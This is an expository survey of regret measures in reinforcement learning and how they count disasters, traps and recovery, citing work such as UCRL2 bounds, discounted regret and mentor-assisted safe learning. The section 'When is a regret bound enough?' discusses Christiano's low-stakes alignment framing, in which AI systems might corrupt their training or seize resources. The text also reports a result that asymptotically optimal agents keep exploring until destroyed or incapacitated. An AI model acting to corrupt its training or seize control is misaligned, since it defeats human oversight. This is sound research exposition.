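The diameter counts how long recovery takes, whatever the agent earns on the way. Dai and Walter replace it with the maximum expected hitting cost, which counts the reward lost on the way:

$$\kappa = \max_{s,s'}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}(r_{\max}-r_t)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the first time the agent reaches $s'$. A route's shortfall is the total by which its rewards fall short of the highest possible reward, and $\kappa$ is the smallest shortfall of any route between the pair of states for which that minimum is largest.

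The reward lost while traveling between states matters because UCRL2 is optimistic. It considers all the models that fit its data and adopts a policy that is best, or nearly so, in the most favorable of them. From a lower-valued state, the learner could travel to a higher-valued one and continue from there, so the two values cannot differ by more than the reward lost on the way. Jaksch and colleagues count the maximum reward as lost at every step, while Dai and Walter subtract what the agent earns along the way. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the larger of $\kappa$ and 1 can replace $D$ in the UCRL2 bound. The algorithm stays the same and does not need to know $\kappa$ or $D$.

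In the original plant this changes nothing. Every repair step earns the lowest possible reward, so the hitting cost is 900, the same as range times diameter. But suppose repairs last a million steps on average and the plant still earns 0.999 per step during them. This disaster also loses about 1,000 in total reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the diameter is a million but the hitting cost is only about 1,000, so the bound on regret falls by a factor of a thousand.

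The hitting cost also depends less than range times diameter does on how the owner books the loss. Suppose an accountant enters the whole disaster at the careless step, as a reward of −999, and enters normal income of 1 for every repair step. The total is unchanged, but the reward range is now 1,000, so range times diameter rises from 900 to 9,000, while the hitting cost rises only from 900 to 1,000. Moving reward along a path this way is called potential-based reward shaping, which designers use to speed up learning without changing the long-run average of any policy. Dai and Walter prove that, if the optimal gain is below the maximum reward, shaping can change the hitting cost by at most a factor of two. The proof uses the fact that shaping doesn't change the total loss around any closed loop, which here is 1,000 for one disaster and its repairs.

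Hitting cost can even distinguish some harmless one-way changes from harmful ones. The diameter is infinite for both the costly upgrade and the permanent ruin. But the rebuilt plant earns the maximum reward of 1.01 at every step, so never returning to the old plant adds nothing to the hitting cost, which is 1,000.1, the reward lost during the upgrade. In the ruined plant, each step falls 1 short of the maximum forever, so the hitting cost is infinite. This distinction depends on the rebuilt plant earning the maximum reward. If the learner had to allow for rewards of up to 2, the hitting cost of the upgrade would also be infinite.

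### Disasters that come in a row

Many disasters can follow one another even when cumulative regret is small. Jaksch and colleagues call an episode of UCRL2 ε-bad if its average regret per step exceeds $\varepsilon$, and they prove that the total number of steps in such episodes grows only like $\log T$. But under the theorem those steps can still come in long blocks, and UCRL2's rule for switching policies makes the blocks longer.

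UCRL2 chooses a policy and follows it for a whole episode, which ends when the learner has used some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. An operator who knows that no reward can exceed 1 need not test carelessness, because careful operation already earns that much. But if the operator allows for rewards of up to 2 and has had 20 disasters, carelessness eventually looks possibly worthwhile again, because the algorithm needs stronger evidence to rule anything out as time passes. The operator then chooses the careless policy and cannot reconsider until 20 more disasters have happened. This test lasts 200 steps and adds 20,000 to regret. The next one brings 40 disasters in a row. The waits between tests also lengthen enough to keep total regret logarithmic.

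Boone and Gaujal (2023), in *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes*, introduced a measure that detects these runs, called the regret of exploration. It is the expected regret over the $T$ steps that begin when a learner gives up an optimal policy to try a worse one. The measure takes the limiting worst case over later and later starting points, so early mistakes have no influence. If it grows in proportion to $T$, late trials of worse policies can continue at a steady loss for any length of time.

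*Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) proves that this happens to the standard algorithms that use the doubling rule, including UCRL2. The theorem covers models in which every policy keeps returning to all the states and the learner must explore forever. A single run of KLUCRL, a refinement of UCRL2, shows the effect, with periods of bad play that lengthen long after the initial learning phase.

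Their first remedy, from 2023, was to compare the current policy with the best plausible alternative during an episode and stop once it looked clearly worse. This made the regret of exploration logarithmic, but only for models with deterministic transitions, and it required heavy computation. The 2025 remedy keeps the simple counting rule and changes the factor. An episode now ends once the number of uses of the current action in its state exceeds

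$$\bigl(1+f(t_k)\bigr)\max\{1, N\},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier uses, $t_k$ is the step at which the episode began, and $f$ shrinks toward zero. With $f(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and 20 earlier disasters, one more careless step late in the run is enough to end the episode.

Stopping early helps only if the learner then chooses differently. It usually does, because a few new observations of a rarely used action sharply reduce the uncertainty that made the action attractive. Bad policies therefore quickly stop looking attractive after a short test, while a good policy's estimated value fluctuates only slightly because a few observations add almost nothing to a very long record.

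With $f$ chosen between suitable limits, the new rule makes the regret of exploration grow like $\log T$ without changing the order of the worst-case bound on total regret. Boone and Gaujal remark in their 2024 slides that someone who cares only about regret has no reason to replace the doubling rule. The 2025 guarantee holds in the long-run limit and under certain conditions on the model. Without prior knowledge, it requires that every action can lead from any state to every other state. This plant has a fixed sequence of repairs, so its operator would need to know in advance which transitions are possible. Each test of carelessness still brings a loss of at least 1,000, because the rule shortens the run of disasters but cannot prevent the first.

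Another approach limits the damage during learning by comparing the learner with a policy already in use. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses the lack of guarantees about the policies a learner uses before it finds a good one. It presents two optimistic algorithms that, with high probability, never violate a constraint based on the existing policy's performance, and its regret bounds show that the constraint does not hinder learning.

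### When is a regret bound enough?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and only about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize control of resources from people.

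To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system produces output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs, and let $k$ be the delay before training on one decision can influence another. Christiano's target is a total utility within

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned system would achieve. The product $\rho k$ is the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. He notes that the bound is meaningful only if this damage is small compared with everything at stake.

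His argument adds up losses much as Bellman gaps do, since $U_t$ also values each decision as if all later ones were right. In the plant, carelessness lowers this value by 1,000, so $\rho$ is 1,000. If retraining takes effect after ten steps, $\rho k$ is 10,000. Leaving aside the constant hidden in the $O$, the permitted loss equals the plant's entire normal output at $T = 10^8$ and falls to 1% of it at $T = 10^{12}$. If the disaster costs a trillion, the permitted loss doesn't fall to the plant's normal output until $T = 10^{26}$. For permanent ruin, $\rho$ is as large as the plant's total output, so the permitted loss always exceeds everything the operator could lose.

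Christiano proposes to reach the target by continually training the system on its own decisions with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which adjusts the network slightly after each batch. This method has a proven regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no false minima). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and he offers only informal reasons to expect a similar result for them. The argument also assumes a training signal whose estimates of differences in $U_t$ are correct on average. He accepts that nobody can compute these differences, because some consequences appear only years later, and he would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation.

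He thinks decisions that are each low-stakes can still be unsafe together. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people could not understand what the AI systems were doing, the situation could still deteriorate gradually. He takes up the low-stakes case first because he can define it cleanly, and leaves handling catastrophes as a separate problem that he does not yet know how to formulate.

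## With what is the agent compared after a disaster?

Regret after a disaster depends on whether the benchmark starts from the agent's original state or its current one. After a plant is permanently ruined, its operator's regret against a careful operator who started with the same plant grows by 1 at every step. Measured against the best anyone could do with the ruined plant, regret stops growing, because the plant earns 0 whatever its operator does.

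*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the problem to an example called Heaven or Hell. An agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent cannot tell which is which. If the reward is 1 per step in Heaven, 0 per step in Hell, and 0 on the step when the agent chooses, then an agent that enters Hell has a regret of $T-1$ after $T$ steps, compared with one that started in the same place and entered Heaven.

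No learning algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both this example and a second version with the two actions swapped. An agent that picks the first action with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $(1-p)(T-1)$ in one version and $p(T-1)$ in the other, so its expected regret is at least $(T-1)/2$ in at least one of them. Tossing a fair coin minimizes the larger of the two regrets. Researchers who want sublinear regret must rule out such cases, give the agent some help, or change the benchmark.

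### Regret on the agent's own states

Most work on regret in discounted problems changes the benchmark. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define regret as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_t)-V^{\pi}_t(s_t)\right].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best discounted value from the state the agent has reached, and $V^\pi_t(s_t)$ is the expected discounted value of continuing the learning algorithm from there, including whatever it learns later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best value at the start of Heaven or Hell is 99. An agent about to enter Hell will collect nothing, so its first shortfall is 99. Once it is in Hell, both terms are zero at every step, so its regret stays at 99.

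Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, replace $V^\pi_t$, the value of following the agent's changing policy, with $V^{\pi_t}$, the value of the stationary policy the agent is using at step $t$, calculated as if the agent would never change it. They expect $V^\pi_t$ to give lower regret because a learner's policy improves over time, but they know of no formal conversion between the two.

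The two versions can give very different shortfalls for the plant. If the operator is careless at the first step and careful ever after, the version that evaluates the changing policy gives a shortfall of 956, the discounted loss from the disaster. The stationary version treats that first step as the start of endless carelessness, which is worth −9,900 against a best value of 100, so it gives 10,000. If the operator instead plans to be careless only at step 1,000, the stationary version still gives 10,000, but the changing-policy version gives about 95,600. It counts the coming disaster at every earlier step too, with a weight that grows as the disaster approaches. Ji and Li's expectation fails here because this operator's policy gets worse before it gets better.

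Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, subtract the rewards actually received:

$$\text{Regret}_\gamma(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\gamma)V^*(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the best discounted value into a reward per step. The table gives the regret under each definition when the agent makes its only mistake at the first step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a run long enough to include all the repairs.

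| Definition | Entering Hell | Plant disaster | Permanent ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, from the common start | $T-1$ | 1,000 | $T$ |
| He and colleagues, changing policy | 99 | 956 | 100 |
| Ji and Li, stationary policies | 99 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Liu and Su, rewards received | 0.99 | 956 | 1 |

In the three discounted versions, permanent ruin adds a bounded amount and then nothing. Under the definition with a changing policy, ruin that happens later can add more, again because the discounted sums from earlier steps include it, but never more than $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000. In all three versions, the disaster that the plant recovers from adds more than ruin does.

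Liu and Su's figures for Hell and ruin are so low because of what happens to the benchmark. We can rewrite their regret using the discounted Bellman gap, the value an action gives up compared with the best action. In a model without randomness,

$$\text{Regret}_\gamma(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_\gamma(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\left[V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)\right].$$

Entering Hell has a gap of 99. But the best value available to the agent falls from 99 to 0, and the last term subtracts 0.99 times that fall, or about 98, leaving a regret of 0.99. An agent that enters Heaven has the same regret, because it also receives no reward at the first step, where the benchmark is 0.99. If Heaven had a lever that gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, an agent that went to Heaven and tried the lever once would have a regret of 1.49, more than an agent that went to Hell.

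Liu and Su prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, their regret differs by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ from $(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the agent's shortfalls in discounted value. This margin is unimportant for long runs with many mistakes. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, which equals the entire discounted value of Heaven.

### What do bounds on these measures promise?

He and colleagues give an algorithm, UCBVI-γ, whose regret is at most of the order

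$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and once $T$ is large enough. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The bound contains no diameter and needs no assumption about which states can reach which. Park, Kwon and Lee (2024), in *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation*, study average and discounted reward side by side, and they too need a finite diameter only for the average-reward bound.

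The discounted bound therefore also holds in Heaven or Hell, where every algorithm has linear regret from the common start in at least one version. It can hold there only because the sum leaves out the difference between the two destinations after the first step. Without restarts, He and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may enter bad states early and stay stuck there, so their guarantee does not ensure that it learns a good policy. They call this the fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

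Liu and Su have a separate reason for moving away from the usual average-reward benchmark. They describe a poor region and a rich region joined by a chain of $N$ states, each with a reward of −1. An agent with fewer than $N$ steps left should not set out for the rich region, yet the average-reward benchmark for that agent is the rich region's reward per step from the start. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in the poor region and 3 in the rich one, and $N$ is 1,000. Leaving the poor region then increases total reward only if the agent has more than 2,000 steps left. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted benchmark for an agent in the poor region is 1 per step, which is what an agent with 500 steps left can earn.

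This is a good argument for a shorter horizon, but it doesn't require the benchmark to start from wherever the agent ends up. The best 500-step total from the common start is also 500, and comparing an agent that entered a trap with that total would still count the full loss.

### Which losses can the agent still do something about?

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, defend the forward-looking comparison more directly. They take the shortfall at a single step $n$,

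$$V^*(s_n)-V^\pi_n(s_n),$$

and call it *residual regret*. It is one term of He and colleagues' sum. They then split the expected discounted regret from the common start, measured in the value of rewards at step $n$, into three parts:

- *finite-time regret*, the reward already missed before step $n$;
- *state regret*, the best value from the state an optimal agent would have reached by step $n$, minus the best value from the state this agent has reached;
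- *residual regret*, the value the agent will still miss by not acting optimally from its present state.

For an agent that entered Hell 100 steps ago, the total is about 270 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. About 170 of this is finite-time regret and 100 is state regret. The residual regret has been zero since the second step.

Adelman and colleagues call the first two parts sunk because nothing the agent does from step $n$ onward can change them. Residual regret is "controllable" because the agent can still switch to a better policy. Their example is close to Heaven or Hell. A decision-maker who is nearly sure of a false hypothesis enters the wrong one of two absorbing states and discovers the error after one reward. From then on, the decision-maker makes the best available choice, which yields 0.5 per step, while the right state would have yielded 1. Undiscounted regret grows by 0.5 per step forever,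 but residual regret soon reaches zero because the decision-maker has nothing left to learn.

This comparison is right for an operator whose plant is already ruined, because they can use it to decide whether to change how they run the plant. But someone choosing a learning algorithm for a new plant decides before step 0, when none of the three parts is sunk. Plaut and colleagues object on these grounds to regret "relative to prior errors". They argue that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward.

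State regret also distinguishes a recoverable disaster from a trap. Five steps into the plant's disaster, state regret is about 490, and it falls to zero when the repairs end. After permanent ruin, it stays at 100. Residual regret is zero in both cases once the operator stops making mistakes.

Adelman and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected residual regret of Thompson sampling shrinks to zero exponentially fast when there are finitely many candidate models. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws a model at random, according to the models' current probabilities, and acts as if that model were true. The theorem requires every action to give every next state a positive probability density, which excludes absorbing states. It therefore doesn't cover the paper's own example of the wrong turn, or the ruined plant.

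### Optimal in the limit

Learning theorists who study very general environments often require only that an agent behave well in the limit. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its shortfall from the best value still available tends to zero in every environment of a given class. The agent is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of its shortfalls over time tends to zero in every such environment. They scale discounted values so that these lie between 0 and 1 whenever rewards do.

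An operator who has any finite number of disasters and is careful from then on meets the strong condition in the original plant. An operator who has disasters at steps 25, 36, 49 and every later square meets only the weak one, because the shortfall returns at each disaster but affects a shrinking share of the steps. An operator who ruins the plant at once meets both. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that deliberately entered an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, since every policy does equally well there. They write that the problem seems unavoidable when an agent learns in an environment with traps.

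Even this undemanding standard is hard to meet. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, they prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting scheme. The proof starts with an environment where one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking the second action many times in a row, since each long run would noticeably lower its value. But in another environment, identical in everything this agent will ever observe, a long enough run of the second action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this and stays at least 1/4 below the best value.

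With geometric discounting, a weakly optimal policy exists, but no computer program could carry it out. Under the quadratic weights that Hutter recommends, no weakly optimal policy exists, because the agent's horizon grows with its age. An adequate test at age $t$ has to last about $t$ more steps, and tests that long take up too much of the agent's life.

An agent can therefore be asymptotically optimal only if it keeps exploring, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work out what this leads to. They prove that such an agent must "try everything" infinitely often. As a result, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed at some point or loses the ability to bring its destruction about, which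 they call being incapacitated. (They allow that the word is unfair to a chess-playing agent that never had that ability.)

The theorem assumes, roughly, that the environment does not offer the agent near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that recognized such an offer could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the conclusion holds even without this assumption for all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. In a plant where carelessness causes permanent ruin, such an agent keeps returning to the careless action until it ruins the plant or can no longer do so, and it still counts as asymptotically optimal afterwards.

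### A mentor who starts from the same place

Plaut and colleagues keep the common start and give the agent help instead. At any step the agent may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the agent's present state. Regret is the expected difference between two separate runs of $T$ steps from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

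The mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, and $s^m_t$ is the state the mentor would have reached. The goal is to keep both the regret and the number of questions sublinear in $T$, so that the agent eventually performs as well as the mentor and asks less and less often.

The analysis splits this regret into two parts by adding and subtracting the reward the mentor would earn in the agent's states. *State-based regret* is the mentor's reward in the mentor's states minus the mentor's reward in the agent's states. *Action-based regret* is the mentor's reward in the agent's states minus the agent's reward there. Both use only the immediate reward at each step.

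If the mentor enters Heaven and the agent enters Hell, all $T-1$ of the regret is state-based. In the plant's disaster, with a careful mentor, the careless step adds 100 to action-based regret because a careful operator in the same state would have earned 1 instead of −99. The nine repair steps add 900 to state-based regret. After permanent ruin, action-based regret is 1 and state-based regret is $T-1$. The Bellman gap instead assigns the disaster's entire loss of 1,000 to the careless choice.

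Their algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action. It follows a prediction only if the present state is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an earlier state in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took the predicted action. Otherwise, the agent asks and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions. At the first step it has not yet asked the mentor anything, so in Heaven or Hell it asks at once and follows the mentor.

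When each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from a logarithm and factors that depend on the problem. The guarantee needs neither resets nor a communicating MDP, and the agent never has to observe its rewards. It does need several other things:

- The agent observes the state fully and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier states.
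- Advice carries over between nearby states. Using the mentor's action from state $s'$ in state $s$ changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most a constant times the distance between them.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn from limited data. If the states can arrive in any order, the condition is stricter than if their distribution is spread out.

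Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that, without a condition like the second, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the policy class is simple and the states are spread out. They argue that the condition is reasonable if the description of a state captures what matters. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, and if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description should place the two far apart.

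The exponent is a serious practical limit. With one dimension the bound grows like $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3%, if we leave out the other factors. With ten dimensions it is about 530,000, or 53%, and the share doesn't fall to 3% until $T$ reaches $10^{33}$. The growth comes from having to cover the whole space with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could reduce it, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

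The agent can also only be as good as its mentor. If the mentor declines the costly upgrade, an agent that declines it too has zero regret. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent in a finite state space can do better and approach optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

### Why the total chance of catastrophe has to vanish

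The proof goes through a separate model in which the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ causes no catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is then the product of these probabilities. Plaut and colleagues define one regret as the difference between the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's products, and another as

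$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_t(s_t,b_t)-\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $b_t$ is the one the mentor would take in the same state. The second regret compares the two on the agent's own states, as the discounted measures do. It nevertheless registers a trap, because the probability of falling into one is itself what the sum measures.

Sublinear regret is far too weak a target here. Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the run lasts $T$ = 1,000,000 steps. If the agent adds a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ = 0.001 at each step, its regret is $\sqrt{T}$, which would be excellent for ordinary rewards, but its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is practically zero. With a risk of $1/T$ per step, regret is 1 for a run of any length, and the chance is still only 37%. With a risk of $T^{-3/2}$ per step, regret is 0.001 and the chance is 99.9%.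 Total regret must therefore tend to zero as $T$ grows, which Plaut and colleagues call *subconstant* regret.

The total cannot fall during a run if the mentor is optimal, since each step can only add to it. The target instead compares runs of different planned lengths. An agent with a longer run ahead of it must be more cautious from the start, so the algorithm sets its familiarity threshold at $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. In one dimension this is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.0001 for a run of 100 million. The resulting bound on the additive regret is of the order

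$$L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\sigma^{+}\right),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly advice loses its value with distance, $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $\sigma^+$ depends on how concentrated the states are. Even with one dimension, $L$ and $d$ equal to 1, $\sigma^+$ equal to 0 and no hidden constant, the bound is about 0.44 for a million steps. It falls to about 0.03 for $10^{12}$.

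For regret in ordinary rewards to be sublinear, the total additive catastrophe regret must be subconstant. With rewards between 0 and 1, a single wrong turn can lose up to 1 at every remaining step, or about $T$ in all. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret against the mentor is at most $T+1$ times the additive catastrophe regret, so this bound would be linear if the catastrophe regret only stayed constant. As with a small chance of ruin at the plant, any fixed chance of entering Hell makes expected regret linear, so the chance of error has to shrink as the run gets longer.

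Plaut and colleagues also want to study agents that learn caution without a mentor. They suggest that an agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning. Their current model does not capture this because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from its own losses.

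## When does a loss count as recoverable?

In ordinary speech, the plant's disaster is recoverable and its ruin is not. Theorists who want to prove that an agent can learn from its mistakes need a more exact line, and where it falls depends on how they measure reward. For average reward, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* calls an MDP recoverable if it meets the condition that Dai and Walter assumed in their work on regret, an optimal gain that is the same from every state:

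$$\max_s g^*(s) - \min_{s} g^*(s) = 0.$$

The original plant meets this definition, but a plant that carelessness can ruin does not.

The definition does not depend on the size of a temporary loss. The plant would still be recoverable if the disaster reduced total reward by a trillion or the repairs took a million steps. But if a careless step permanently lowered the reward from 1 to 0.999999, the plant would be irrecoverable, even though the lost reward would take a billion steps to equal the loss from one ordinary disaster.

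The definition compares rewards, whereas the test in earlier work was whether the agent can return to the state it left. Some changes can't be undone but do no harm, such as mixing cream into coffee. The costly upgrade fails the older test, because the old plant is gone for good, but it passes the newer one.

Recoverability also depends on what the agent can do. Someone who drops a glass and has only glue cannot restore it, though a better-equipped person might. The thesis therefore considers adding a reset, an action that returns the agent to its starting state for a reward of zero. In robotics, this could be a technician replacing worn parts. With a reset, even the ruined plant has an optimal gain of 1. A finite number of resets doesn't lower the gain, so the thesis counts resets separately when it compares learning algorithms.

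One weakness of the definition is that it applies to a whole model rather than to individual choices. For example, two plants with no route between them, one earning 1 per step and the other 0, form an irrecoverable MDP even though no operator can make a mistake in it. Zurek and Chen's concept of a gain-dropping action is more useful for judging a particular decision.

### How long does it take to catch up?

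Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, study environments where rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. These environments have no convenient list of states, so they compare histories instead. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history that could occur, some policy still attains the best possible long-run average reward with probability 1. Because the average may never settle, they use its upper limit, the highest level it keeps returning to.

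They also define a stronger condition, *value-stability*. Imagine one person who has acted optimally from the start and a latecomer who has spent $k$ steps acting badly, then learns how the environment works. Let $R_n$ be what the first person can expect to earn over the next $n$ steps, and $R'_n$ what the latecomer earns. The environment is value-stable if the latecomer always has a policy for which

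$$P\bigl(R_n - R'_n > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon\bigr) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)/k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows and the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ is finite, for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The terms with $\varepsilon$ and $\varphi$ allow for ordinary bad luck. The important term is $d$, the cost of catching up, which must become negligible compared with the time already spent.

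In the original plant, a latecomer needs at most nine more repair steps, so it loses at most 900 while catching up. A fixed loss of a trillion would also count as recoverable. Ryabko and Hutter prove that every finite communicating MDP is value-stable, although they call such MDPs "ergodic".

The reward lost during recovery can grow with $k$ when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent is on an endless ladder where only the bottom rung gives reward, at 1 per step. If it climbs for $k$ steps and can descend only one rung at a time, it needs $k$ steps to get back. The environment is recoverable, because the best achievable average reward is still 1 after any finite climb, but it is not value-stable. The environment would be value-stable if the agent could drop to the bottom in a single step.

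Ryabko and Hutter also consider ladders where many rungs give reward and there may be no best rung, so even an optimal agent keeps climbing. With a one-step drop to the bottom, these ladders are value-stable too, because an optimal agent can climb slowly enough to be no higher than rung $\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. Catching up after $k$ steps then takes about $\sqrt{k}$ steps, or 1,000 steps after a million.

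### Why recoverability is not enough for learning

The difference matters once the agent has to find out which environment it is in. Suppose the agent has two actions, *work* and *dig*. Working always gives a reward of 1. In the plain environment, digging always gives 0. There are also infinitely many treasure environments, numbered $s = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. In environment $s$, digging gives 2 once the agent has worked at least $s$ times and its longest unbroken run of digging exceeds the number of times it has worked. Until then, digging gives 0.

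All these environments are recoverable. In the plain one the agent can always go back to work, and in a treasure environment it can always dig long enough to start earning 2 per step. But an agent that has worked 1,000 times must dig more than 1,000 times in a row to learn whether there is a treasure. If it finds nothing, its average reward falls to just under one half, and it has ruled out only the environments numbered up to 1,000. It can then work until its average is back to 0.99, which brings it to about 100,000 working steps. The next test must then last more than 100,000 steps, and it halves the average again.

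No single policy attains the best average in every one of these environments. A policy that eventually stops testing will miss the treasure in some environment and earn at most 1 per step there instead of 2. If a policy never stops testing, its average repeatedly falls to one half in the plain environment, where just working would earn 1.

The difficulty comes from the treasure environments, which the agent can rule out only by digging for as long as it has already worked. The plain environment does not cause it, since digging there has no later effects and the agent can catch up at once. If the agent knew it was in one of the treasure environments, it could keep testing until a test succeeded and so attain the best average. Value-stability is therefore not strictly necessary for learning.

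Ryabko and Hutter prove two theorems that match this example:

- For any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy attains the best long-run average in every one of them.
- For any countable class of recoverable environments, some policy attains the best upper limit of the average in every one of them.

The first theorem rules out the swings in the example, but the second permits them because the average returns arbitrarily close to 1 between tests. Ryabko and Hutter had already proved the first theorem two years earlier, in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), before they introduced recoverability as a separate condition.

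The proof of the first theorem uses a learner that acts on one hypothesis consistent with its experience and occasionally tries another that predicts a higher average. If the new hypothesis is correct and value-stable, the predicted reward must arrive after a delay that is a vanishing share of the time elapsed. If the reward has not arrived by then, the learner can reject the hypothesis, at least when the environment is deterministic. Failed trials therefore have less and less effect on the average.

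The class must be countable even when mistakes are trivial. Suppose the agent has to predict a sequence of bits, and each wrong guess loses one unit of reward but has no further effect, so the agent can catch up immediately. But for every deterministic policy there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong, so no such policy can learn the class of all sequences.

For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter prove a weaker guarantee. They define a worst-case value as the average reward the agent can still secure after the most damaging finite history, and show that a learner can achieve at least this average under a similar condition on catching up. If carelessness ruins the plant and a ruined plant earns nothing, the worst-case value is 0 and the guarantee is trivial, but if a ruined plant could still earn 0.4 per step when run well, the learner would be guaranteed an average of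 at least 0.4.

### Recovery when rewards are discounted

Ryabko and Hutter suggest that their results also apply to discounted value, because average and discounted values have the same limit by Hutter's theorem. That theorem requires both limits to exist. An operator who has a disaster at every square-numbered step from 25 onward averages 1 in the long run. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, drops by 9.6 at each new disaster, so it has no limit.

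Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define recovery directly in terms of discounted value. Like Hutter, they give each date $t$ a fixed weight $\gamma_t$ and divide by the sum of the weights still to come. Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$ and $V^*(h_t)$ the best discounted value still available after it. Their recoverability assumption is

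$$\sup_\pi\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\bigl[V^*(h_t)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[V^*(h_t)\bigr]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from the start, and another follows any policy $\pi$ until step $t$ and then acts optimally. For a loss to count as recoverable, the difference between their prospects at step $t$ must tend to zero as $t$ grows, however bad $\pi$ is. Adelman and colleagues call this difference state regret.

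With a fixed discount factor, the original plant does not meet the assumption. The worst an operator can do before step $t$ is to leave the plant with nine repair steps to go, which lowers the scaled value by $100(1-\gamma^9)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 8.6, however large $t$ is. A higher discount factor makes the loss smaller, but it still does not depend on $t$. The plant would meet the assumption only if the loss from repairs shrank toward zero as $t$ grew.

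Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is very strong under geometric discounting, because the agent's horizon does not grow and the environment must therefore allow faster and faster recovery. Some environments still satisfy it, such as a choice between slot machines, where a bad choice affects only the current reward.

If the horizon grows without limit, the difficulty disappears for every finite communicating MDP. One suitable choice of weights is

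$$\gamma_t = \frac{e^{-\sqrt{t}}}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

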